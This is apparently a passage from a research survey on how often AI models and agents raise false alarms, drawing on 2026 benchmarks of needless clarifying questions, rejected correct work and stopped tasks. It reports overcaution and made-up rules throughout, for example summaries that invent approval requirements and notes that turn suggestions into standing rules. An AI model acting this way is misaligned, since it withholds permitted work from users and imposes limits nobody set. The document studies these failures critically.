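A model's reply may also leave out doubts that appear in its reasoning. One user in *RPCBench* wanted a water bottle that was compact enough for minimalist backpacking but held a gallon. Qwen3.5-Plus reasoned that no bottle of that size could be compact, then recommended a gallon jug without mentioning the contradiction. Across the seven models whose reasoning Chen and colleagues could read, the replies left out 27% of the faults identified in the reasoning. They report no equivalent figure for sound requests. If the reasoning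 about those requests contains unfounded doubts, a prompt or training method that makes models include more of their doubts in their replies would raise the false-alarm rate above 0.55%.

### From 0% to 100% in one model

A false-alarm rate also depends on where in a task the tester places the controls. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, told AI agents to end some replies with a tag naming the stage of the task, such as "completed", to signal whether the surrounding software should continue. A false alarm in this study is a tag where none is due. The rates show how much the position of a control can matter, but they don't measure how often a model flags conflicts.

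The agent had to add a tag whenever it wrote a reply based on the result of a software tool, and had to leave it out when it called a tool. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. In each, the model received a fixed history up to a chosen point and produced the next turn. The controls came at four points:

- **Start:** the user has made a request, and the agent hasn't used a tool yet.
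- **Approval:** the user has approved the first action, so the agent should call a tool.
- **Next step:** the user has approved the second action, so the agent should call another tool.
- **Thanks:** the agent has reported that the task is finished, and the user thanks it.

They tested nine deployments, each a model with particular settings, and repeated every scenario 20 times. The approval figures come from an earlier run with seven of the nine. These are the false-alarm rates for six of them:

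| Deployment | Start | Approval | Next step | Thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | not tested | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | not tested | 0% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| GLM-5.1 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 50% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In eight of the nine deployments, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on where the control was placed. In the ninth, GLM-5.1, it ranged from 0% to 99%. The average rate across all nine was 70% at the start, 3% at the next step and 93% after the thanks. A tester who had placed every control at the next step would have concluded that false alarms are rare.

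The rates are low after an approval because the agent should then call a tool, and a turn that consists only of a tool call has no text to tag. At the start and after the thanks, the agent has to write something. Tests of conflict flags have the same problem. An assistant that responds to "Copy the marketing images to the Virginia bucket" by only running the command writes no text, so it can't raise a false alarm. If the user writes "Explain how you would copy the marketing images to Virginia", the assistant has to answer in prose and may well mention the EU rule. A control set needs both kinds of request, with separate results for each.

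Each of the three newer controls was a slightly changed version of a point where a tag was due, so paired discrimination also applies to them. Qwen3.5-35B gave the correct tag about 98% of the time when it had just finished a task. But it also added a tag to every reply to the user's thanks, so its paired discrimination there was zero, as it was for the five other deployments that always did this. Without the thank-you message, the test would have made Qwen3.5-35B look almost perfect at reporting finished tasks.

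Some of these false alarms are defensible, though. The instructions define one tag as meaning that "required information is missing and the user must clarify", which exactly describes the start of many tasks. Only a separate clause, about replies based on a tool result, rules the tag out. Adding "completed" to "You're welcome" is also accurate and probably harmless. The models seem to have read the rule more broadly than intended, as many people might. Wang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of the effect of placement than of how often these models make real mistakes.

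### One sentence about the empty case

Instructions can matter as much as placement. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) kept the cases fixed and changed the prompt. It tested an assistant that gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 the current weather and any official US alerts for a place. The model then fills in a form with a primary concern, a severity level and a list of preparations. The controls were 32 recorded cases with no active alert, and any severity other than "none" counted as a false alarm.

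The prompt used in the finished product contains a sentence about this empty case. It tells the model to say plainly and briefly that there are no alerts, and not to invent urgency. Fadurudeen added the sentence to a neutral prompt and removed it from the product's prompt:

| Prompt | False alarms in 32 controls |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 28 (87.5%) |
| Neutral, with the sentence | 10 (31.3%) |
| Product | 0 (0%) |
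| Product, without the sentence | 1 (3.1%) |

The sentence prevented most of the false alarms in the sparse prompt but made almost no difference in the product's prompt, so something else in the product's prompt was also preventing them. It isn't clear why the neutral prompt did so badly, but a form with a field for the "primary concern" may encourage a model to find one.

Most of these alarms were mild. Of the 28 under the neutral prompt, 27 were rated "minor". If only alarms rated "moderate" or worse are counted, the neutral prompt's rate falls from 87.5% to 3.1%.

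The experiment doesn't establish whether the sentence also made the model miss real alerts. Fadurudeen hand-labelled the 69 replies to cases with an active alert under the neutral prompt and found that none denied the danger. For the version with the added sentence, Fadurudeen relied on a keyword program that had found only 4 of 57 such denials in the main study. The sentence may therefore have shifted the criterion, as steering did in Dong and colleagues' experiment, without making the model better at judging danger. The experiment also covered only one model and one system, which Fadurudeen built. Its 10 false alarms in 32 are compatible with a true rate from 18% to 49%.

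If the prompt in a conflict test includes instructions for reporting a conflict, it should also include instructions for what to do when there isn't one. Otherwise the missing instructions may cause some of the false alarms.

### Reviewers who saw more reasoning rejected more good work

Material that accompanies a request can also change the rate, even when it contains no new evidence. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations made by another assistant. Each of the 19 tasks gave the model a user's criteria, several candidate restaurants and short excerpts from customer reviews. In one version of each task, the assistant recommended a restaurant that met every criterion, and in the other it recommended one that failed exactly one. When the user wanted a good French restaurant in Nashville on a budget, for example, Le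 Sel was correct and Chateau West was too expensive.

The researchers then varied the *procedural trace*, a written account of the steps the assistant claims to have taken. The most elaborate trace added a claim to have rechecked a particular criterion, which in the faulty version was the one the restaurant broke. These are the combined results when the excerpts didn't say which restaurant they described:

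| Trace | Faulty recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | −1.12 |
| Every criterion in turn | 100% | 60% | −1.59 |
| Every criterion, with a claim of rechecking | 100% | 60% | −1.58 |

A confident account made reviewers reject more correct recommendations. The effect differed greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates for the two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

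Many of these rejections were reasonable. The reviewer was instructed to verify claims against the evidence, but often couldn't because the excerpts lacked restaurant names. This was the stated reason for about 60% of the false alarms. When the researchers added the names, that reason disappeared and the overall false-alarm rate fell from about 52% to 30%. The labelled version is the fairer test, and longer traces still increased false alarms in that version for three of the five models. Gemma 3 27B's false-alarm rate, for instance, rose from 5% to 30%.

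Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces shifted the criterion without affecting sensitivity. The shift in false alarms is clear, but the claim about sensitivity is weaker because the reviewers caught nearly every error. They missed four of about 285 without a trace, which gives a d′ of 2.42, and none with a detailed trace, which gives 2.66. Had they caught those four, d′ without a trace would have been about 3.2, and detailed traces would seem to have lowered it. Settling whether traces affect sensitivity would require harder errors.

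Project histories often contain similar claims. For example, an assistant's notes might record that it "checked every file against the storage rules". A model that reads many such notes could become more suspicious of harmless requests. Nobody has tested this on project decisions, but the notes are also worth matching between conflict and control histories.

### Pairs in a long history

*RPCBench* shows that models can object to about half of the faulty requests without objecting to sound ones, at least when all the relevant evidence is in the same short prompt. On a real project, the EU rule might have appeared weeks earlier, among thousands of unrelated messages.

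Even a little irrelevant material seems to matter. When Chen, Wu and Chang removed everything unnecessary from the context of 400 faulty requests, the models' combined score for detecting, explaining and handling the fault rose from 0.53 to 0.67. They didn't repeat this with sound requests, so the effect of irrelevant material on false alarms is unknown. It could reduce them if a model loses track of the EU rule, or increase them if the model remembers the rule but loses track of its cancellation.

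To test for the second problem, a tester has to change the history and keep the request the same. The user types "Back up the customer database to Virginia" in both versions, but the team dropped the EU rule in the fifth week in only one. An assistant that objects in both cases has missed the cancellation, and one that objects in neither may have missed the rule. The two-by-two design described earlier varies the wording of the request, so it doesn't cover this. The tester could also repeat the pair with increasing amounts of work between the cancellation and the request, to find out how much makes the assistant start to confuse the two histories. None of the experiments in this section did that.

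## Agent tasks that count unnecessary questions

A chat assistant can question a request with little delay, because the user is there to answer. An agent working through a long task with software tools often has nobody there to answer, and a false alarm is then a question that stops work that could have continued. Suppose the booking team asks an agent to move the whole website overnight, and at midnight it stops to ask whether the marketing images may go to Virginia. The work waits until someone answers in the morning.

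To test whether agents ask unnecessary questions, researchers usually provide a tool for asking questions and a *simulated user*, a language model that has the full instructions and answers in the user's place. Since an agent can ask several questions during one task, the tester can measure either the share of questions that were unnecessary or the share of sound tasks that the agent interrupted. The two results can differ greatly.

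### Fifty questions for five gaps

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks that an agent can rarely complete without asking for help. Half are software repairs and half are database queries. Specialists made them by adding three to five *blockers* to tasks that models could usually solve. A blocker is a gap that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing details, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a query for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric. The contradictions are the closest to conflict items, but the main results combine all three types.

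Most blockers come to light only after the agent has started work. When it asks a question, a language model compares the question with the list of blockers. If the question matches one, the agent gets the missing information. Otherwise it gets the fixed reply "irrelevant question". The main score, Ask-F1, combines two shares:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- recall = blockers resolved / all blockers
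- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions on a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A plain average of recall and precision would be 44%.

The table shows the results for the four main models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The last column is the number of questions per task multiplied by the share that were irrelevant.

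| Task type and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Irrelevant questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22.3% | 0.4 |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32.1% | 0.8 |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 44.5% | 4.3 |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 57.5% | 2.1 |
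| Software: GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33.2% | 0.7 |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 35.6% | 0.9 |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41.1% | 1.4 |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 29.9% | 3.5 |

All four models left many blockers unresolved, which fits the earlier finding that models mostly err by staying silent. GPT-5.5, a later model, had the best combined Ask-F1 (53%) and solved 29% of the tasks.

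Precision alone is a poor measure of how often an agent interrupts. On database queries, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same precision, but Claude asked more than four times as many irrelevant questions per task because it asked far more questions of every kind. Ask-F1 doesn't reliably predict success either. On software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but solved the most tasks.

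Some of the "irrelevant" questions were probably reasonable. In a check against human labels, the model that matched questions to blockers recognised 91% of the relevant ones, so a flawless agent would still lose some precision. A sensible question about something that isn't on the list also counts as irrelevant.

### Why precision doesn't replace control tasks

Control tasks are still useful even though Ask-F1 already penalises needless questions. Every task in the benchmark contains at least three blockers, so an agent that asks questions out of habit will ask about some of them.

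Suppose a task has ten details that an agent could ask about, four of which are blockers, and the agent asks a separate question about each detail. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 40%, so its Ask-F1 is 57.1%. That nearly equals Claude Opus 4.6's score on database queries, the best result in the table. Such an agent may be hard to build, since it has to find the ten details first and vague questions get no credit. Still, the example shows that Ask-F1 penalizes an agent only mildly for asking ten questions, compared with the severe penalty for asking fifty.

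If the user had supplied all four missing answers at the start, the same agent would ask ten unnecessary questions. Ask-F1 can't measure this, because recall is zero divided by zero when a task has no blockers. Two agents could have identical scores on all 300 tasks even if one never interrupts a task that has no blockers and the other always does.

Trinh and colleagues already had suitable control tasks. In their full-information condition, the agent receives the answer to every blocker at the start, so it has no reason to ask about them. They report how much text the agents processed in this condition, but report the number of questions only for the condition in which the agent needed to ask. Running the full-information tasks with the question tool switched on would measure how many unnecessary questions agents ask, and each task would closely match its blocked version.

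The missing controls matter more when developers use the score for training. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. With these values, asking a question increases the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. On a task with four blockers, this lowers the threshold for a question about a new blocker to about 15%.

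After training, both precision and recall improved on new tasks, so the model hadn't just learned to ask more questions. But the new tasks, like the training tasks, all contained blockers. A model trained this way could learn to assume that something is always missing, and neither the training nor the test would reveal it.

### Sound tasks that a question leaves unfinished

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes the opposite approach by including many tasks that need no question. Its benchmark, SABench, has 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 45, the request is ambiguous, for instance when the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded and Alice has sent two with that subject. The other 156 are unambiguous, but many are still tricky. In one, the agent must reply to the latest request for a packet, and the inbox also contains an older request and a similar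 email from someone else. A careless agent might pick the wrong email, and an overcautious one might ask which one the user means.

All 11 models had instructions to ask if a request was ambiguous. On the ambiguous tasks, they changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs. On the unambiguous tasks, the rate of unnecessary clarification ranged from 2.6% to 17.3% across models. A run counted as unnecessary clarification if the model changed nothing, failed the task and ended with a question.

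The two extremes were both Gemini models. The last row shows how an agent that always asks would score.

| Agent | Ambiguous tasks: acted before asking | Unambiguous tasks: needless question | Unambiguous tasks: finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 17.3% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 2.6% | 94.2% |
| Always asks | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that always asks would rank first on safety, because it never does anything the user hasn't authorised, but it would finish none of the 156 unambiguous tasks. The benchmark counts the goal of every ambiguous task as met, so the agent's overall success rate would be 22%, compared with an average of 89% for the real models.

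The two Gemini models seem to differ mostly in criterion. If every ambiguous run in which the agent changed nothing counts as a hit, d′ is about 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 2.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, a gap that could easily be chance with only 45 ambiguous tasks. Their values of c are 0.05 and 0.85, so Gemini 3.1 Pro held back on much weaker evidence of ambiguity.

Needless questions also caused 27 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 29 failures on the unambiguous tasks, and four of Gemini 3 Flash's nine. SABench has no simulated user to answer, so a question ends the run and the agent gets no credit. In an office, someone could answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro might then finish more tasks than Gemini 3 Flash.

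Some of the questions may have been necessary. Volunteers judged a sample of the tasks, and a clear majority reached a verdict on 48 of the unambiguous ones. They agreed that no question was necessary on 40 of these, but thought the agent should ask on the other eight. If the same proportion held for all 156 tasks, about 26 would need a question, almost as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro asked. Nobody checked whether it asked its questions on those tasks, so the 17.3% could be anything from mostly false alarms to mostly good judgement.

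The counting rule can also miss unnecessary questions. If an agent archives one email and then asks a needless question about the next, the question doesn't count because the agent has already changed something. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on incomplete instructions, has a broader rule. It counts any explicit request for information or permission that the task needs, even if the agent keeps working, but not optional follow-ups unrelated to the task. It would be useful to report both kinds of count for false alarms, because a question disrupts the user less when the agent keeps working.

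In a further experiment in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three models were told to stop and ask before sending anything outside the organisation or changing something the user hadn't named. The instruction reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

That loss is larger than it looks, because 45 of the 115 tasks were ambiguous and counted as successes whatever the agent did. The entire loss came from the 70 unambiguous tasks. GPT-5.4 finished 65 of these without the policy and 46 with it, a drop of 27 percentage points. The agents presumably stopped to ask, as instructed. Whether those questions were false alarms depends on whether the organisation really wants to approve every outgoing email.

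### Questions about what the user had already said

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) examined what agents' questions were about. They took 74 web tasks, such as booking a trip or hiring a freelancer, and had simulated users with different ages, jobs and habits make each request in their own words. The nine models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could ask up to five questions per task. They asked 609 questions in total:

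| Subject of the question | Share of 609 questions |
|---|---|
| A requirement the user had already stated | 53% |
| A requirement the user had left out | 24% |
| No requirement of the task | 23% |

Three quarters of the questions appear needless at first, partly because many users had asked to approve a step before the agent took it. For example, one user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer, so "The price is fixed at $1,800. Shall I send it?" is a question the user had requested, even though it concerns a requirement the user had already stated. On tasks that involved an action, agents asked a question in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review something first and in 16% of runs where the user told them to go ahead. The 53% therefore includes an unknown number of questions that users had requested.

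Li and colleagues also gave each model the 74 original instructions, without a persona's omissions or additions, and the rates on these are closer to a false-alarm rate. On the 36 action tasks, the share of runs with at least one question averaged 14%, ranging from 0% for Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to 28% for Claude Opus 5.5. On the 38 information tasks, the average was 5%, and GPT-6 Astra asked most often, at 21%. Li and colleagues didn't classify these questions separately, and some may have been sensible checks before an agent spent money or sent a message. With only 36 action tasks, each run changes a model's rate by almost three percentage points.

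Li and colleagues also tested whether needless questions do harm beyond the delay by requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. On the original action tasks, where the instruction was already complete, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. Five tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success.

In all five cases, the simulated user answered with a condition that wasn't in the instruction, such as a year that didn't match the website's data. The agent followed that condition and never completed the action. In the main experiment, 78% of the simulated users' answers also added details that weren't in the task. A real customer would know which year they meant, so part of this harm comes from the simulation. But real people also answer carelessly, especially when they have already given the information once.

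The simulated user therefore affects how much a needless question harms the agent's result. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, the agent gets the same fixed reply to every irrelevant question and can continue as before. In SABench, a needless question makes the agent fail the whole task, and in PersonaCUABench the agent may receive a false instruction in reply. The same agent could have quite different success rates in the three tests even if it asked the same number of needless questions in each.

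### Labels for over-clarification

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, had a language model read the agents' questions and label what was wrong with them. They had removed details from longer tasks, such as the name of a file or the colour of a table header, to make 285 incomplete versions. The label for over-clarification covers three faults:

- The agent repeats a question or asks for something the user has already told it.
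- It asks about information that the instructions contain.
- It asks at least three questions that bring little improvement in the result.

Only the first two faults clearly match the definition of a needless clarification. The last fault depends on how well the task went, so the same three questions could be acceptable in a run that succeeds and excessive in one that fails. Questions the agent could have answered by looking around are also needless, but they fall under a separate label for badly aimed questions. The over-clarification rate could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of false alarms.

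Among runs with at least one question, the rate was 8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12% for Gemini 3 Pro, 15% for Claude Opus 4.5, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 38% for GPT-5.2. Leaving out the runs without a question makes the models look more alike than they were. GPT-5.2 asked something in 280 runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 132, so the label applied to about 106 and 11 runs respectively. That is a ratio of nearly ten to one, while the published rates differ by a factor of about five.

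The benchmark has no complete tasks on which the agents could ask questions, but it has something close. Pu and colleagues call a version "benign" if agents could reliably infer the missing detail and finish the task without help. In one experiment they tried GPT-5.2 with four styles of prompt and recorded how often it asked a question:

| Prompt style | Detail essential (40 versions) | Detail easy to infer (15 versions) |
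|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74% | 58% |
| Reason before each step | 68% | 61% |
| Act, then review | 68% | 55% |
| Plan first | 77% | 88% |

GPT-5.2 hardly distinguished between gaps that mattered and gaps that didn't, and with the planning prompt it asked more often about those that didn't. Questions about gaps that didn't matter aren't pure false alarms, because a detail was missing and a cautious colleague might have checked it. The instructions also told agents that the task might lack critical information and to ask for missing details. As with the prompt that told GPT-4o to look for contradictions, this probably increased the number of questions.

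Changing the prompt reduced the number of questions Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked from 266 in 300 runs to 124. The first prompt described a user waiting beside the model to answer, and the second described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Answers from the user improved the average result by 25.6 points with the first prompt and 16.7 with the second. The extra 142 questions therefore added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, compared with 0.13 per question for the busy executive. The extra questions helped less on average, but many of them can't have been needless, because the results did improve.

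### Agents that can only stop

Some agents have no way to ask questions. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps by tapping and typing. Their benchmark, ConflictGUI, contains requests that make no sense, such as tapping the delete button to save a file, or that don't fit the screen, such as tapping a red button when all the buttons are blue. The right response is to stop and report that the task can't be done.

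Most of the benchmark covers a single step, but a smaller test covers longer tasks where the conflict appears only after several steps. For example, the user might ask for an item that the agent finds is missing when it reaches the right page. This test has 50 feasible tasks and 50 conflicting ones, so an agent that always stops would score 50% overall. An agent that completes every feasible task but never notices a conflict would get the same score.

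Huang and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handled 2% of the conflicting tasks correctly without help, 12% with a prompt to check whether the request was feasible, and 36% with their own method, ConflictGuard. ConflictGuard combines the prompt with steering, the technique that Dong and colleagues used to shift a model's criterion. The steering pushes the model towards stopping, and it is applied only when the model's internal activity resembles the activity that conflicting requests produce.

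The overall success rate rose from 26% without help to 42% with ConflictGuard. Because the two halves are equal in size, these figures also give the success rate on the feasible tasks, which was 50% without help and 48% with ConflictGuard. Across these 100 tasks, ConflictGuard led to success on 17 more tasks with conflicts and one fewer feasible task. That is encouraging, but 50 feasible tasks are too few to rule out a larger drop.

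A false alarm in this test occurs when the agent stops without reason on a feasible task, but the published result shows only that the agent failed. With ConflictGuard, Qwen3-VL-8B failed 26 of the 50 feasible tasks, and it could have done so by stopping needlessly, tapping in the wrong place or getting lost between pages. Counting the failed runs that ended with the agent reporting the task as impossible would give the false-alarm rate directly.

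An agent that stops too readily does score lower on the feasible tasks, though. In the single-step test, Huang and colleagues removed the condition from ConflictGuard, so that it steered the model towards stopping on every request. Success on feasible requests fell from 71% to 46% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 77% to 29% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

### Precision, question rate and task success

Suppose a tester gives three agents 50 tasks that each contain one conflict and 50 matching tasks that contain none. A simulated user correctly answers every question an agent asks, and the agent then continues.

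| Agent | Conflict tasks with a question about the conflict | Precision on conflict tasks | Clean tasks with a question | All tasks finished correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks only when there is a conflict | 40 of 50 | 100% | 0 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Also asks when there is none | 40 of 50 | 100% | 30 of 50 | 90 of 100 |
| Never asks, but guesses well | 0 of 50 | No questions | 0 of 50 | 90 of 100 |

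All three agents have the same task success. The second agent's needless questions don't lower its score because the simulated user answers them correctly, and the third agent's guesses count as much as informed choices.

Such lucky guesses do occur. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites using images from the user's point of view. Reviewers re-examined 23 successful runs by one model, Terra, on tasks that called for clarification. In 20 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one. Task success measures whether the user got the right result, which is what most users care about, but is a poor measure of whether the agent knew when to ask.

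Precision on tasks that contain a conflict measures how well an agent targets its questions. It can fall even as the agent becomes more useful. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that act on a user's phone, adding a separate clarification step raised recall and task success but lowered precision. In the example above, precision is 100% for both agents that ask. Pooling all 100 tasks would lower it to 57% for the agent that also questions clean tasks, but that figure would change with the proportion of test tasks that contain a conflict.

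The question rate on clean tasks is the only measure that separates those two agents regardless of the proportion of conflicts. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports the complement of this rate, the share of clear tasks on which a model responds without asking anything. The question rate counts a task the same way whether the agent asks one short question or ten long ones, so it is useful to report the average number of questions per clean task as well.

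On a long project, whether a task is clean depends on the history as well as the request. *iPrefBench* distinguishes missing details that the agent could find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. For example, if the booking team chose Frankfurt for backups in week two, "Which region should I use?" is an unnecessary question in week ten, even though the latest request doesn't name a region.

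## Long projects where decisions pass through files and summaries

If an assistant asks in week ten which region to use, the question is needless only if the assistant can still find the decision from week two. On a long project, it may no longer be able to read the original conversation. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it periodically replaces most of the history with a summary. After this step, called *compaction*, the assistant continues from the summary and any files it has kept. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a ten-day series of experiments in which the agents started again from a fresh context 47 times.

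A project's dependence on records matters more than its elapsed time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls a task long when its outcome depends on keeping information across repeated interactions, and the paper's main example lasts 22 minutes. A tester can therefore recreate much of the difficulty of a ten-week project in an afternoon by placing a compaction between the decision and the request.

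Suppose the booking team typed "Drop the EU rule" in week five, but the assistant's notes still say "Customer data stays in the EU". In week ten, a user asks for a backup of customer data in Virginia. A new session that has only the notes asks whether it should break the EU rule. The question is unnecessary, but the model judged correctly from the notes it had. Training it to ask less would be the wrong fix, because it would then also ask less about real conflicts.

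The opposite error makes an assistant look better than it is. If the notes have lost the EU rule, the assistant makes the backup without asking and passes the control item, although it has no record of the rule. Such losses may be fairly common. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) followed 269 constraints that users had set in real coding sessions, and 48 of them (18%) were missing from the summary after a compaction. Agents later broke 7 of the 24 missing constraints that came up again (29%) and 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

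To expose a lost rule, each sanctioned change needs a matching conflict item with the same rule and the same number of compactions.

### Permissions that go missing from notes

No published test seems to report how often assistants raise false alarms about earlier decisions on a long project. The dialogues in UC-Bench have about three turns. DynaRev, by Zhang and colleagues, scores only whether the agent meets the revised goal. The tasks by Huang and colleagues are longer, but the request conflicts with what is on the screen rather than with an earlier decision.

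*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) contains the nearest substitute, a test of permissions. One model, the writer, reads an organisation's history in 5 to 18 blocks and keeps notes on who may do what. Another model, the executor, receives only the notes and a request. Each authorised request is paired with an unauthorised one that differs in one detail. In one history, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 at a caterer on lunches and coffee, then narrows this to lunches. An order for lunches is then authorised, but the same order for reception refreshments isn't.

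The authorised requests work like control items. These are averages over purchasing, cybersecurity and finance:

| How the writer kept its notes | Authorised requests not carried out | Unauthorised requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, written once from the full history | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Free text, updated after each block | 9.8% | 14.9% |
| Structured records, written once | 4.1% | 0.8% |
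| Structured records, updated after each block | 5.5% | 27.7% |

With correct notes, both executors carried out every authorised request and no unauthorised ones, so nearly all these failures came from the notes. The middle column gives an upper limit on false alarms because it counts refusals, questions and wrong actions together. Its figure for purchasing reached 17% when the writer updated free text block by block.

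An assistant's own activity can make the notes worse. After each request, Cerruti and colleagues added the executor's decision to the history and had the writer update its notes. After three rounds, the share of authorised requests that the executors carried out was 14 percentage points lower than in a control condition with the same number of neutral updates. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. An assistant might therefore become more obstructive as a project goes on, even if the users change nothing.

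Notes can also leave out what the user said. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) compared histories in which the same statement came either from the user or from a source that couldn't speak for the user. Across 49 combinations of model and note-taking instructions, the notes included the user's statement only 61.5% of the time. In a separate experiment, telling the models to keep that passage raised the figure to 98%, so they were able to record it but often left it out. The statements were mostly facts, preferences and procedures, so a blunt instruction such as "Drop the EU rule" may be kept more often.

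The notes also overstated the authority of 17.8% of the statements from other sources. On the booking project, the notes could record a contractor's suggestion to keep backups in Ireland as a standing decision, and the assistant would later defend it as a rule even though nobody had made that decision.

### Restrictions that appear in handoff summaries

In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for rules of this kind in the summaries that agents write for themselves. Small open-weight models worked on record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks. A hidden ledger listed which actions were allowed, which were forbidden and which needed approval. Partway through, the model wrote a summary, the software deleted the history, and a *successor* (the same model in a fresh session) continued from the summary. In one summary, the next step was to request approval to publish a draft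 on an internal wiki, although the ledger allowed publishing without approval.

To measure the effect of such sentences, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and ran the successor four times with each of several versions of the summary. For the main comparison, Chu replaced the unsupported restriction with neutral filler. The table shows how many runs had the successor asking for confirmation at least once.

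| What the successor received | Development tasks, 256 runs | Held-out tasks, 148 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The original summary | 251 (98%) | 126 (85%) |
| Filler in place of the restriction | 151 (59%) | 119 (80%) |
| The summary without some other sentence | 251 (98%) | 126 (85%) |
| The true permission in place of the restriction | 6 (2%) | 43 (29%) |
| The full history | 179 (70%) | 51 (34%) |

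Removing the false restriction had a large effect on the development tasks, which Chu used to build the experiment. The main test used held-out tasks, and Chu fixed the analysis before running them. On these tasks, the number of runs with a question fell only from 126 to 119, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.58).

Two later experiments on new versions of the held-out tasks were inconclusive. In one, the number fell from 121 to 106 of 156 (p = 0.027), but Chu planned that experiment after seeing the null result, and the effect is no longer significant if either of two small groups of runs is left out. In the other, which also had a fixed plan, the number fell from 118 to 107 of 136 (p = 0.11). The development tasks clearly show that an invented restriction can make a successor ask for confirmation, but the evidence that this happens more generally is weak.

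The restrictions in the two sets also had different origins. On the development tasks, nearly all were invented. On the held-out tasks, most arose after the system rejected an agent's request to publish to the wrong place, and the summary misstated the rejection as a general need for approval. Deleting that sentence still left the successor without the right place to publish, while correcting it supplied the place. Most of these successors asked about a target that the ledger didn't allow, so their questions weren't false alarms in the usual sense.

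The 85% isn't a false-alarm rate either, because Chu selected summaries that contained a false restriction. Such summaries were rare. In the follow-up batch, AI readers confirmed a false restriction in 39 of 2,138 summaries (1.8%), and in 3 of 1,130 (0.3%) for a much larger model, Kimi K2.6. But each task had only one handoff. If the same risk applied independently to each of 47 handoffs, the chance of at least one false restriction would be about 58% at the higher rate and 12% at the lower one. Nobody has measured the actual chance over so many handoffs.

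Chu's last experiments are more useful to anyone who wants fewer false alarms. In 46 of the 64 development cases, the agent had already guessed in its earlier reasoning that the action might need approval. The system prompt contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with one that limited this to actions for which the rules or the user's request require approval, and ran all the held-out tasks with both prompts:

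| Tasks in which the agent asked for approval, of 3,840 | Vague sentence | Specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| For an action that needed none | 485 (13%) | 178 (5%) |
| For an action that needed it | 2,205 | 2,199 |

Needless requests fell by nearly two thirds, while necessary ones hardly changed. The new sentence seems to help models tell the two apart, unlike the prompts that only made them more or less ready to object. It works here because every required approval is written down. On a project where people know that Maria decides about storage but nobody has written it down, the sentence could stop the assistant from asking questions it should ask.

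### Instruction files that nobody updated

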